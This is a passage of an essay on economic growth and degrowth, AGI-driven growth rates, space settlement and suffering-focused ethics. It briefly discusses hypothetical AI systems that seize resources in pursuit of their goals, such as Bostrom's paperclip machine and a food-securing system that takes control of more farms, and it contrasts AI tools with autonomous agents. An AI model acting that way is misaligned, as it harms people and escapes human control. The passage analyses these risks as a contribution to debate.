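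Climate is only one of nine "planetary boundaries", limits that earth scientists have proposed for processes such as the water cycle and the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus. *Planetary Health Check* (2026), from the Potsdam climate research institute PIK, reports that seven have been crossed. All seven are getting worse, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*. Four are in the high-risk zone: climate change, the loss of species and ecosystems, the nitrogen and phosphorus flows, and pollution with synthetic substances. The other three that have been crossed are land use, fresh water and ocean acidification.

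A planetary boundary marks where scientists think risk starts to increase, and crossing one doesn't mean collapse will follow. Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist argued in 2012 that six of the nine boundaries have no known global threshold, so people have to weigh costs and benefits when deciding, for example, how much land to farm. Damage can also fall without degrowth, as it has for the ozone layer, one of the two boundaries not yet crossed. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying it, and world output has almost tripled since. However, the recovery has slowed, and ozone is still below its mid-twentieth-century level.

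Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh criticise the quality of degrowth research. In *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), they classed almost 90 per cent of 561 studies as opinion rather than analysis. Few used data, and even fewer used formal models. Most of the studies that looked at public support, including the most solid, concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible. Kallis and colleagues deliberately include research that never uses the word "post-growth", which gives them better evidence about working hours and public services. But a growing country could adopt many of the policies this evidence supports. Van den Bergh prefers "agrowth", his term for setting environmental policy directly and ignoring what happens to GDP.

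### What AGI would change

Machines today need people to work with them. If a company doubles its machines but not its staff, its output less than doubles, so investment alone can't sustain very fast growth. This limit would disappear if machines could do all the work, including building more machines. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $70 of output a year, their owners invest half of this in more machines, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out. Then

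growth rate = 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.30, or 30 per cent a year

AI systems that did research could raise the rate further by improving the machines. But rich countries today produce roughly $30 of output for every $100 of capital. At that ratio, the same calculation gives growth of 10 per cent, so automating all labour wouldn't raise growth to 30 per cent unless machines also became far more productive.

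*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) converts several published estimates into annual growth rates. The highest comes from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and the next highest from a model by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The bank Goldman Sachs and the economist Daron Acemoglu expect much slower growth.

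| Estimate | Annual growth | Doubling time if it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 1950 | 2.07% | 34 years |
| Acemoglu | 2.19% | 32 years |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.74% | 26 years |
| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI scenario | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 2.6 years |

The low and high estimates mostly concern different technologies. Acemoglu multiplied the savings AI makes on a task by the share of tasks it could profitably take over within ten years, which he estimated at about 5 per cent. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the low estimates are based only on the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4. They are therefore poor evidence about what AGI would do. Growth might still be modest after AGI if some essential work could not be automated. For example, if people have to do half the work of building a house at their present speed, machines can at most double the speed of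 building. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the growth models and calls their results "radically assumption-sensitive".

Suppose the high estimate is right, and that energy use per unit of output falls by 10 per cent a year, about nine times as fast as in the past. Energy use is then multiplied each year by

1.30 × 0.90 = 1.17

An economy growing at 17 per cent a year doubles in about 4.4 years and is nearly five times as large after ten. If energy use grew at the same rate, Murphy's 430 years until waste heat boils the oceans would shrink to about 63. Growth would slow long before then, but limits that seemed too distant to matter would become a problem for people already alive. Keeping energy use constant would require cutting energy per unit of output by about 15 per cent every year. That might be possible for a while if most of the growth consisted of better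 software, but *Is Decoupling GDP Growth from Environmental Impact Possible?* (Ward et al., 2016) argues from a simple model that GDP can't grow indefinitely without using more energy and materials.

AI could also help to cut emissions, for example by finding better materials for batteries. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose weighing such savings against the emissions from AI systems themselves and from faster economic growth. The result depends heavily on how much faster the economy grows. To offset the extra growth, AI would have to reduce emissions per unit of output by a further 0.7 per cent a year under Goldman Sachs's growth estimate, and by a further 13.5 per cent a year under Korinek and Suh's.

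### The economic alignment problem

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that society must first align its economy with human wellbeing. They expect that companies developing AGI in an economy whose goal is endless growth will in effect train it to pursue growth, and that it might then treat people as resources.

One of their remedies is to replace optimising with "satisficing", which means meeting several thresholds without pushing any one goal to an extreme. They take the thresholds from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a minimum for needs such as health and housing, and its outer ring is the planetary boundaries. Suppose an AI system compares three plans for a dry region that can spare 100 units of water. Plan A yields an output of 150 but takes 130 units of water and leaves a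 fifth of the people badly housed. Plan B yields 120 and takes 95 units, Plan C yields 105 and takes 70, and both house everyone. A system that maximises output picks A, whereas one that satisfices rejects A and accepts either B or C. People then need some other reason to choose between B and C, and somebody has to decide what counts as adequate housing. Mill, Keynes and Rawls also had to answer that question, and their answers differed.

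Satisficing may not make a powerful system safe either. Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that turns everything into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. He also considered one whose goal is to make exactly a million. It can never be certain it has counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. Similarly, a system tasked with ensuring that everyone has enough food could always make this a little more certain by taking control of more farms.

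O'Neill and colleagues offer a partial answer. They want people to prefer AI tools, which help someone solve a specific problem, to AI agents, which make decisions on people's behalf. They adapt this from the social critic Ivan Illich, who contrasted tools that make people more independent with tools that make them dependent. A system that can only suggest a food policy is less dangerous than one that can carry it out. But companies and armies that let AI act for them may move faster than those that don't, so a society that refuses agents faces the same problem as one that stops growing while its neighbours continue.

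Environmental critics of growth recommend caps to counter the rebound effect, for instance on data centres' energy use. If chips become twice as efficient under a cap, companies can do twice as much computing but can't use more energy. A cap would not necessarily stop economic growth. If the world held its total energy use constant and energy per unit of output fell by 10 per cent a year, output could still grow by 11 per cent a year. The environmental argument therefore supports limiting energy and material use regardless of GDP growth, which is close to what Daly and van den Bergh recommend.

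Their proposals for work fit AGI less well. They want a job guarantee, shorter hours, and AI to do the tasks people dislike. But when they compared 417 occupations, they found that AI now threatens satisfying jobs at least as much as dull ones. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages collapse before automation is complete. Sharing the remaining work would then no longer give people enough to live on, so they would need another source of income, such as the wealth taxes that O'Neill and colleagues also propose.

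Schmelzer and the economist Steffen Lange wrote *The case for AI degrowth*, a *Nature Human Behaviour* article that DegrowthUK (2026) circulated in October. In an earlier article on Europe in *Beyond Growth*, Lange and Schmelzer (2025) argue that there is no realistic way to make renewed growth environmentally sustainable, including through digital technology. They recommend redistribution, sufficiency and economic security instead.

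### Whether AGI would inherit growth as a goal

O'Neill and colleagues argue for the link between a growth economy and a growth-seeking machine but don't test it. Taken literally, the claim doesn't match how developers train language models. They first train a model to predict text, then reward it for answers that people rate highly or that pass a check, such as code that runs. No step rewards the model for raising GDP. A person who grows up under capitalism doesn't necessarily want GDP to rise either.

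A growth economy could still influence an AI system in less direct ways. Models learn from text in which most governments and businesses treat growth as desirable, and they may pick up that assumption. Researchers could check this by training otherwise identical models on texts that favour either growth or sufficiency, then asking them to divide a limited resource. Companies that compete for customers may also reward a model for holding people's attention, or release it before testing it properly. This seems the most plausible part of the argument, but it concerns competition and haste more than growth, since rival governments with no interest in profit could rush in the same way.

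The paperclip example also counts against the claim. Bostrom's machine is dangerous because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. A machine built in a post-growth society to restore forests could take land from people for the same reason. Ending the pursuit of growth might give developers valuable extra time to solve this problem, but they would still have to solve it.

### Replacing nature and valuing it for itself

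Most arguments for degrowth judge environmental damage by its effects on people. If only those effects matter, it would be acceptable to destroy part of nature as long as people replaced whatever it did for them. Economists call this view weak sustainability. A society passes the weak test if the combined value of its made capital, such as machines and buildings, and its natural capital, such as forests and fisheries, doesn't fall. Strong sustainability requires that natural capital doesn't fall, or at least not the parts that nothing can replace. If a country cuts down forests worth 10 and builds hospitals worth 15, it passes the weak test but fails the strong one.

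The economist Robert Solow defended the weak version by arguing that people owe later generations the capacity to live well rather than any particular thing. The Pacific island of Nauru suggests how this can go wrong. Phosphate mining stripped about four fifths of the island, and the government put part of the proceeds into a trust that was once worth over a billion Australian dollars. Bad investments and overspending used up nearly all of it by the early 2000s. A supporter of weak sustainability can say that Nauru failed the test because M fell too, but the islanders could not get their land back when the money was gone. Daly objected more generally that made and natural capital mostly work together, so that a bigger fishing fleet is useless without fish.

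AGI could weaken this objection. If machines could cheaply pollinate crops, grow fish in tanks and take carbon dioxide out of the air, people would need less from wild nature. Krutilla's forecast that technology would not produce substitutes for canyons might also prove wrong, at least for visitors who couldn't tell a simulation from the real thing. As substitutes improve, the case for preserving nature depends more on whether nature matters apart from its use to people.

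The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess thought that living things have value apart from their usefulness to people. In 1973 he contrasted a "shallow" ecology movement, which fights pollution for the sake of people in rich countries, with a "deep" one that recognises in principle "the equal right to live and blossom" of all living things. He and George Sessions later wrote that people may reduce the richness of life only to satisfy vital needs. Holmes Rolston III, in *Environmental Ethics* (1988), argued that every organism has a good of its own, which it defends by healing its wounds and resisting disease. He thought species have value too, because an extinction ends a whole form of life along with its members. Richard Routley's "last man" thought experiment gives both views some support. In it, the last person alive destroys every remaining plant and animal just before he dies. He harms no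 other human being, yet many people feel that he does something wrong.

The philosopher Peter Singer replies that only beings who can feel have interests, since nothing that happens to a tree matters to the tree. On his view, the last man wrongs the animals but not the forest. Rolston would say that a fungus can harm a tree whether or not the tree feels anything. That is true in one sense, but rust can harm a car in a similar way, so Rolston has to argue that a tree is different because it maintains itself, while a car serves its owner's purposes. Naess's principle also needs a rule for conflicts, because people have to kill other organisms to eat. Still, a person can think that a species has some value of its own without accepting that all life is equal. Anyone who thinks so will see the loss of a species as closing off a choice, even if humans have more options than before.

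### The ecomodernist reply

Ecomodernists also want to protect wild nature, and think wealth and technology are the way to do it. *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), which 18 scholars and campaigners signed, recommends dense cities, intensive farming and nuclear power, so that people can live well on less land. Farming provides good evidence for this, because farmers have more than tripled the world's grain harvest since 1961 on only about 14 per cent more land. Britain has more than halved its domestic emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80 per cent, although the fall in emissions is smaller if imports are counted. Poor people who cook with wood also put more pressure on nearby forests than people who can afford gas or electricity.

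The reply is less convincing for damage that doesn't bother the people who cause it. Kallis and colleagues note that rich countries have reduced local pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, usually through better policy, but that the pattern doesn't hold for greenhouse gases or material use. Higher yields can also make farming more profitable and so encourage farmers to clear more forest unless the law stops them.

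At the highest growth rates AGI might bring, even clean energy would take up a great deal of land. If solar farms supplied all the energy in the earlier example and produced an average of 10 watts per square metre, they would cover an area about the size of Brazil after ten years and more than a quarter of the Earth's land surface after twenty. Nuclear power would need far less space, which is one reason ecomodernists favour it, but it would still produce waste heat.

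Land that people no longer farm stays wild only while nobody wants it for something else, and in an economy that doubles every few years, people will keep finding new uses for it. Ecomodernists therefore also need a limit on land use, such as permanent legal protection for part of the Earth, and a reason for people to respect that limit once they no longer need what grows there.

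## Whether expansion into space keeps options open

An economy that runs short of land on Earth could look for more in space, and supporters of expansion often say this would give later generations more choices. But expansion can mean several things, and people could reverse only some of them.

| Act | Example | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | A sterilised probe photographs a moon of Jupiter | Nothing to reverse, unless microbes from Earth survive on the moon |
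| Securing access | A country builds rockets and keeps them ready on Earth | Yes, by dismantling them |
| Claiming | A company registers the sole right to mine a crater | Yes, by changing the law, though investors would resist |
| Settling | Families move to Mars and have children there | Only by removing them, and perhaps not at all around another star |

Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, defines colonizing space as creating self-sustaining colonies, eventually beyond the Solar System. The strongest arguments for expansion are for this kind of settlement, which is also the hardest of the four acts to reverse.

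### Settlement as insurance

A civilisation with several settlements can survive a disaster that destroys one of them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares one with many independent settlements to a species, which outlives each of its members. Suppose there are three settlements, each with a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in the next thousand years. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent. But if half of each settlement's risk comes from disasters that would destroy every settlement, such as a war or a hostile AI system, the chance is about 5 per cent, and adding more settlements hardly reduces it.

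Greater distance makes shared disasters less likely, but it also makes cooperation harder. Ord expects wars and ideologies to spread between groups of galaxies for as long as the groups can reach one another, which is about another 150 billion years. After that, disasters, help and advice could no longer pass from one group to another.

A settlement also provides no insurance against the loss of Earth until the settlement can survive without supplies from Earth. Refuges on Earth might protect people from many of the same disasters at much lower cost, since even after a huge asteroid strike the planet would have more air and water than Mars. In the very long run, people will need to live elsewhere to survive, because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable. This is a good reason to found a few settlements at some point, but it doesn't require people to fill the galaxy or to start this century.

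Supporters also expect space to allow more ways of life. With enough material and room, people who want incompatible societies wouldn't have to compete for the same land. But Nozick's scheme of many communities depends on members being free to leave, and people in a sealed habitat can leave only if somebody gives them a place on a ship.

### What waiting costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculates what humanity loses by delaying. The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would forgo more than 10 trillion lives, and far more if computers could run human minds. This seems to be an argument for great haste, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering the risk that humanity never settles them by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million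 years. (The argument assumes that it is good to create more people with worthwhile lives.)

In *The precipice* (2020), Ord similarly rejects "a grand strategy of haste", because the expansion of the universe puts galaxies out of reach only slowly. Space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so each year people permanently lose the chance to affect about three of the 20 billion galaxies they could still affect, or roughly one part in five billion. A delay of a thousand years would lose one part in five million, and losing 1 per cent would take 50 million years. If the expansion turns out not to be accelerating, these limits may not apply.

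In the valley, waiting stopped being worthwhile when the chance of losing the site exceeded one half. The physical loss from waiting to settle space is tiny by comparison. Bostrom says that people who care only about those who are alive now or will exist anyway have some reason to hurry, because present people can benefit from settlement only if technology lets them live long enough to see it. Everyone else can wait, provided that nobody takes the galaxies in the meantime.

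### How a small launch could have permanent effects

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that one group could start settling most of the reachable universe within decades. They wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is even more puzzling than people thought. Their plan relies on self-copying machines, which they estimate could weigh as little as 30 grams, because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns.

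The first stage is to take Mercury apart. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the energy to mine the planet and send material into orbit, where it becomes more solar collectors. Each batch takes five years, but every new collector supplies energy for more mining. The machines finish after 31 years, and they remove most of the planet in the last four.

In one version of the second stage, about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes are launched at 80 per cent of the speed of light, two for each of 762 million galaxies. Launching them would take the energy the collectors gather in six hours. On arrival, each probe would build its own collectors and send copies of itself to the other stars in that galaxy.

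Nobody has built machines like these, but Armstrong and Sandberg argue that known physics allows them, and that people could plausibly develop self-copying machines and the AI to run them within the next few thousand years. They consider their assumptions about rockets and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, probes would have trouble getting beyond the nearest galaxies. If each self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the six hours would become 11,400 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a simpler model by the astronomer David Kipping, which leaves out the machinery because guesses about advanced technology tend to become outdated. The model needs only how often settled galaxies appear, how fast settlement spreads and when it begins.

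Once probes have left, it may be impossible to call them back. Suppose people send one out at 99 per cent of the speed of light and change their minds ten years later. A radio message travels only slightly faster than the probe, so it would take 990 years to catch up. By then the probe would have passed every star on its route within 990 light years. Even people living around the nearest star would wait more than eight years for Earth to answer a question.

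Whoever launches first therefore gains a lasting advantage. Armstrong and Sandberg expect some groups to want to launch for moral or religious reasons, and others to escape a government. A government that wanted to leave the universe empty might send out "police probes" first, to stop anyone else from settling it. This would secure access, but launching the probes would be irreversible, unlike keeping rockets on Earth, and whoever programmed them would decide what they allowed for billions of years.

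### Selection for speed

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks who would end up at the frontier if nobody controlled the expansion. In his model, settlers land at an empty star, build up resources and send out "seeds" to found further colonies. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. A colony with 1,000 units of resources, a seed cost of 10 and one survivor in 50 has G = 1,000 ÷ (10 × 50) = 2. It could leave earlier, with only 500 units, and still replace itself. Colonies that do so move ahead of the rest, so in time the frontier belongs to settlers who leave as soon as G reaches 1.

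Small differences in patience then have large effects. Suppose stars are 10 light years apart and ships take 20 years to travel between them. In five thousand years, settlers who stay at each star for 480 years advance 100 light years, while settlers who stay for 80 years advance 500 light years. The volume within 500 light years is 125 times the volume within 100, so the hasty settlers could leave everything within 100 light years to the patient ones and still have over 99 per cent of the stars.

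Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers take what helps them move on quickly and ignore resources that would take longer to use, which could leave plenty of matter for others. Options would be lost mainly because some values would not survive. People who wanted to stay and build something lasting would rarely get anywhere first.

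This depends on settlers having varied aims and enough independence to act on them, and on there being no way to enforce property rights in empty star systems. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that selection needs many generations, whereas their probes would fly directly to distant galaxies. There could be as few as two steps between the original culture and its last colonies. But the values of whoever launched the probes could then spread almost unchanged, which would replace selection with lock-in.

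### Conflict and control

Political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space, even within the Solar System, would make a catastrophe more likely. He counts ballistic missiles, which travel through space, among the most important results of space technology. People who could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. A state that controlled Earth's orbit might dominate everyone below, and colonies that depended on machines for air might become strict dictatorships. Deudney wants people to give up colonisation and use space for arms control and studying Earth.

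Émile Torres, writing in Nautilus, extends the argument to other stars and concludes that colonisation could make human annihilation more likely. Settlements would diverge in biology and politics, and no government could police them all. Each might then fear an attack and consider striking first.

The danger of attack between stars seems smaller than Torres suggests, because an attacking fleet would take decades to arrive and would have old information about its target. Deudney's argument is stronger, since the first settlements would be close to Earth. They would also share more of Earth's risks than distant ones, so early settlement could create much of the danger before it offered much protection against disasters on Earth.

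### The one-eighth rule

Even peaceful growth could use up the Solar System sooner than people expect. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) propose that people use no more than one eighth of its exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. The rest would remain wilderness that people could visit and study but not mine. The total excludes the Sun, and perhaps Jupiter, whose gravity may make extraction too difficult.

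The rule is generous at first. By their estimate, an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. But a million is only about 20 doublings. If use grows by 3.5 per cent a year, roughly as iron production has since the start of the Industrial Revolution, it doubles every 20 years, so people would reach the limit after about 400 years. What follows is much faster:

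- At the limit, people have used one eighth.
- After 20 years, they have used a quarter.
- After 40 years, they have used half.
- After 60 years, they have used everything.

The more distant Kuiper Belt may hold ten times the resources of the asteroid belt, but using them would delay exhaustion by only about another 60 years. Faster growth would leave less warning before resources ran out. If use of materials grew by 18 per cent a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario for AGI, it would double three times in less than 13 years.

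Elvis and Milligan want people to adopt the limit centuries early for two reasons. Few people see a problem while seven eighths of a resource remains, just as most of Mercury would still be there four years before the end. By the time they do see it, companies and populations depend on continued extraction and will resist a limit. The three doublings between the limit and exhaustion are meant to give people time to build an economy that needs no new materials. Elvis and Milligan reject a lower limit, such as one thirty-second, because small errors in the forecast growth rate would produce large errors in the predicted date of exhaustion, and people might stop believing the warnings.

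Rising prices might slow extraction before then, as they often do on Earth. Elvis and Milligan accept that growth usually slows but see no guarantee that it will slow early enough. Deciding what to measure is a harder problem. They suggest surface area for planets and mass for most asteroids, with trade-offs between regions. Using 75 per cent of one region and 25 per cent of a comparable one would count as using half of the two together. Such trade-offs can save iron for later, but they can't protect a particular place, because sparing an asteroid does not restore a valley on Mars that people have mined or contaminated with microbes.

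### Ways to keep the choice open

The simplest policy is to delay settlement, or at least launches to other stars, while letting people explore. Today the few governments that can launch large rockets could enforce this together. Enforcement would be much harder if small groups ever gained the technology that Armstrong and Sandberg describe, so governments would need to agree before then. A delay would put almost no additional galaxies out of reach, but while it lasted, humanity would go without whatever insurance settlement would provide. It may also deny people alive now any chance of living in space.

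In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill includes explicitly temporary commitments and space governance among the ways to keep options open. A temporary commitment expires on a set date unless the parties renew it, so it doesn't bind later generations to a bad rule. Each government would have to enforce it on its own citizens and pressure the others. An expiry date suits a ban on interstellar launches better than a permission, because people can still choose either course when a twenty-year ban ends, while probes launched under a twenty-year permission are already on their way. An expiry date also gives every party a reason to prepare to launch first on the day the ban ends, so the parties should agree in advance what happens if renewal talks fail.

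Space governance could go further, for example by creating an international body that licenses launches and divides up resources. This could prevent a race, because nobody would gain a right to a star system by arriving first. The body would need inspectors, and its members would need a way to stop unlicensed launches. Countries would lose their freedom to act alone, and whoever controlled enforcement might gain the dominance that Deudney fears. The first members could also give themselves permanent shares of space before most of the people affected had been born.

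Some proposals would protect particular places in space as wilderness. According to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), they are usually modelled on the US Wilderness Act or the Antarctic Treaty, and their supporters want to act while human influence in space is still slight. Elvis and Milligan describe a plan for parks on Mars that would ban waste and abandoned spacecraft, restrict travel to fixed routes and require visitors to sterilise the outside of their suits. The parks would be closed to mines and permanent homes. A later generation could change these rules, but it couldn't restore a contaminated park.

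Elvis and Milligan doubt that a central authority could police the whole Solar System, and they prefer negotiation among everyone with a legitimate interest. They note that Soviet central control protected the ancient Belovezhskaya forest, but much of it has been at risk since the Soviet Union collapsed. Negotiation avoids dependence on one ruler, but it needs some penalty for companies that break the limit, because breaking it lets them grow faster than companies that comply.

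Current space law deals mainly with claims to territory. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, no country may acquire territory in space by declaring sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. The treaty also requires countries to avoid harmful contamination and to supervise their own companies. It has no court or police force, so each government enforces it at home, and any country can withdraw with a year's notice. It does not ban settlement or limit growth. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own the materials they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. These countries read the treaty as allowing a company to mine an entire asteroid, even though the company can't own the asteroid itself.

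## Whether a larger civilisation is better if suffering comes first

Bostrom's estimate of what humanity loses with every second of delay in settling space assumes that each additional life would be worth living, but some might not be. A civilisation that settled billions of planets would probably contain people who lived in misery, and perhaps suffering animals and digital minds as well, so growth would increase suffering as well as happiness. People who give priority to preventing suffering therefore have reason to doubt that a larger civilisation is better.

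Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, imagines a future population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 per cent are extremely happy and the rest live in extreme suffering. Those suffering would number 10²⁴, more than a hundred trillion times the present population of the Earth. Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, but he no longer thinks that happiness can justify creating suffering on such a scale.

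### Views that put suffering first

Most suffering-focused views allow other things to matter too, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) points out. They differ mainly in the role they give to happiness.

The mildest view gives suffering extra weight, so that one unit of suffering cancels several units of happiness. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Knutsson and Vinding (2024) support this kind of priority by pointing out that people call it an "emergency" when somebody is starving or under attack, but not when a contented person could feel even better.

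On a threshold view, happiness can make up for a headache, but no amount of it can make up for the worst suffering. The philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson defended such a rule in 1979. He thought it unacceptable to benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if someone else must die or suffer unbearably as a result. Knutsson and Vinding appeal to the victim's own judgement, which they think other people should respect. A person under torture may judge that nothing could compensate for it.

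Strong negative utilitarianism requires people to minimise suffering and gives happiness no weight. Its supporters can still believe that happiness is worth having, but they deny that anyone has a duty to create more of it.

On minimalist views, nothing is good in its own right. *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (Ajantaival, 2021) defines them as views on which one outcome is better than another only because it contains less of something bad, such as suffering or violence. Knutsson and Vinding, who find this plausible, ask readers to picture empty space, which they think lacks nothing and could not be improved. A minimalist can still value friendship and health because they help to prevent suffering.

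Many people who reject all four views accept the Asymmetry, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create miserable lives but no strong reason to create happy ones. Vinding quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson as saying that people are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Under this view, if one person in a thousand is miserable, doubling the population adds miserable people, which is bad, and happy people, which is neutral. The larger population is therefore worse unless the neutral additions can cancel the bad ones.

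### How size multiplies the disagreement

Suppose each unit of civilisation, such as a city, contains 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. If one unit of suffering counts as much as k units of happiness, the value of N such cities is

V = N(10 − k)

The sign changes at k = 10, and growth multiplies whichever sign holds.

| View | Value of N cities | Effect of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering count equally (k = 1) | +9N | Better |
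| Suffering counts tenfold (k = 10) | 0 | No difference |
| Suffering counts fiftyfold (k = 50) | −40N | Worse |
| Only suffering counts | −N | Worse |

A threshold view doesn't fit the formula, because its verdict depends on how bad the suffering is in the worst-off lives. If one city in a million contains a torture chamber, ten cities will probably have none, but a billion cities will have about a thousand, and on this view no happiness elsewhere can make up for the suffering in them.

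People who disagree only slightly can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the far future. Someone with k = 9 values each city at +1, and someone with k = 11 values it at −1. They could easily run one city together, but they would disagree about whether to build a trillion. They might also disagree about the facts, because nobody has measured the ratio of happiness to suffering in a real city. If it were 100 to 1, the sign would change at k = 100.

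Many people are unsure which view is right. Suppose a woman has 80 per cent credence in k = 1 and 20 per cent in k = 50. The expected value of each city is

0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−40) = −0.8

On this calculation she should oppose growth, even though she thinks it is probably good. But the sum assumes that both theories attach the same value to happiness and differ only about suffering. She could equally assume that they attach the same value to suffering and differ about happiness. On the second theory, the city's happiness is then worth 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 and its suffering still counts as 1, so the city is worth −0.8. The expected value becomes

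0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = +7.04

Neither theory specifies which unit to hold fixed, and the sign of the answer depends on the choice. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling the theories so that each one's verdicts vary by the same amount over the available options. If the only options are to grow or not to grow, this weights each theory by its credence, which favours growth by 80 to 20. Without rescaling, extreme theories tend to dominate the result. With happiness as the common unit, for example, a one-in-a-million credence in k = 1 billion would lower the value of every city by about 1,000. The drawback of rescaling is that a theory on which the stakes are enormous gets no more influence than one on which they are trivial.

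### Routes to suffering on a vast scale

The average city in the formula hides s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. A civilisation could be pleasant nearly everywhere and still contain an industry or a war whose suffering outweighed the good elsewhere. In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Tobias Baumann distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of other aims, suffering caused deliberately, and suffering in nature.

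Indifference may be enough to cause the first kind, without malice or war. Most owners and customers of factory farms, for example, don't want to hurt the animals. In a 2017 article on superintelligence, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor consider similar possibilities for digital minds. A powerful AI system might run detailed simulations of people to predict their behaviour, or use huge numbers of simpler programs that learn through something like pain. If those programs can feel, their suffering would grow with the amount of computing, and their owners might never notice it. This route is very uncertain, because nobody knows which programs, if any, could feel.

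Conflict could do more damage with fewer resources. Torres fears wars between settlements, but threats like the earlier one against animals are also a danger. A ruler could threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless a compassionate neighbour made concessions. Baumann has suggested giving an AI system a "surrogate goal", something harmless that it cares about as much as its real aims. The ruler would then have reason to threaten that instead, and nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat. This works only if other parties believe the surrogate goal is genuine and if having it doesn't invite more threats.

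Some people also enjoy cruelty or believe that their enemies deserve to suffer forever. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that people with sadistic or psychopathic traits are especially dangerous in high office, and gave Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. Such rulers eventually die, but a ruler with obedient machines and no need for popular support might be much harder to remove.

Settlers could also spread suffering through nature, by taking wild animals to other planets or by seeding planets with microbes that later evolve into animals. In a stable population, two parents leave on average two offspring that survive to breed. If a frog lays 20,000 eggs in her lifetime, nearly all her young die early, many from starvation or predation. Tomasik has long argued that, for this reason, suffering probably exceeds happiness in nature. The philosopher Gary O'Brien drew a similar conclusion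 in 2022 and opposed seeding lifeless planets. These early deaths may not amount to net suffering, since eggs and very young larvae may feel nothing, but transplanting a whole ecosystem would risk creating net suffering on a large scale, probably irreversibly.

Few of these writers offer probabilities. Tomasik has estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents, a personal judgement not based on a model. His estimate accounts for the possibility that settlers would relieve suffering, for instance on planets where life had already evolved. Sotala and Gloor likewise treat superintelligence as both a possible cause of s-risks and a possible cure. Gloor and Althaus argued in 2016 that so few people work on these risks that more work could be valuable even to people who don't put suffering first.

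### Objections to putting suffering first

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Strong negative utilitarianism seems to require the ruler to use it, since nobody would ever suffer again. Knutsson and Vinding answer that most suffering-focused views avoid this objection because they include a right to life or treat death as a harm. They add that total utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it implies that killing everyone, even painfully, would be right if the killer could replace them with enough happier beings. This second point is a fair reply to a total utilitarian, but it doesn't defend strong negative utilitarianism against someone who rejects both theories.

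In 2010, Thomas Hurka posed a smaller version of the problem. Suppose people could create a world with billions of ecstatic inhabitants, one of whom has a brief toothache. Strong negative utilitarianism implies that they should create nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. Knutsson and Vinding reply that nobody faces such a choice, and that real attempts to create happy populations carry serious risks of severe suffering. They are right, but the example still counts heavily against treating the smallest pain as decisive. It has little force against views that give priority only to suffering above a threshold, since a brief toothache would fall below any plausible one.

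Ord criticised this whole family of views in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013). He objects that a threshold implies there are two pains of almost the same intensity such that no amount of the milder one is as bad as a moment of the other. He also argues that giving suffering extra weight can make things worse for everybody. Suppose an operation would cause a patient 1 unit of suffering and bring her 5 units of happiness, and she considers it well worth having. If suffering is weighted by k = 10, a doctor choosing for her would have to refuse. If everyone in a town needed the operation, the doctor would refuse them all, and they would all think themselves worse off.

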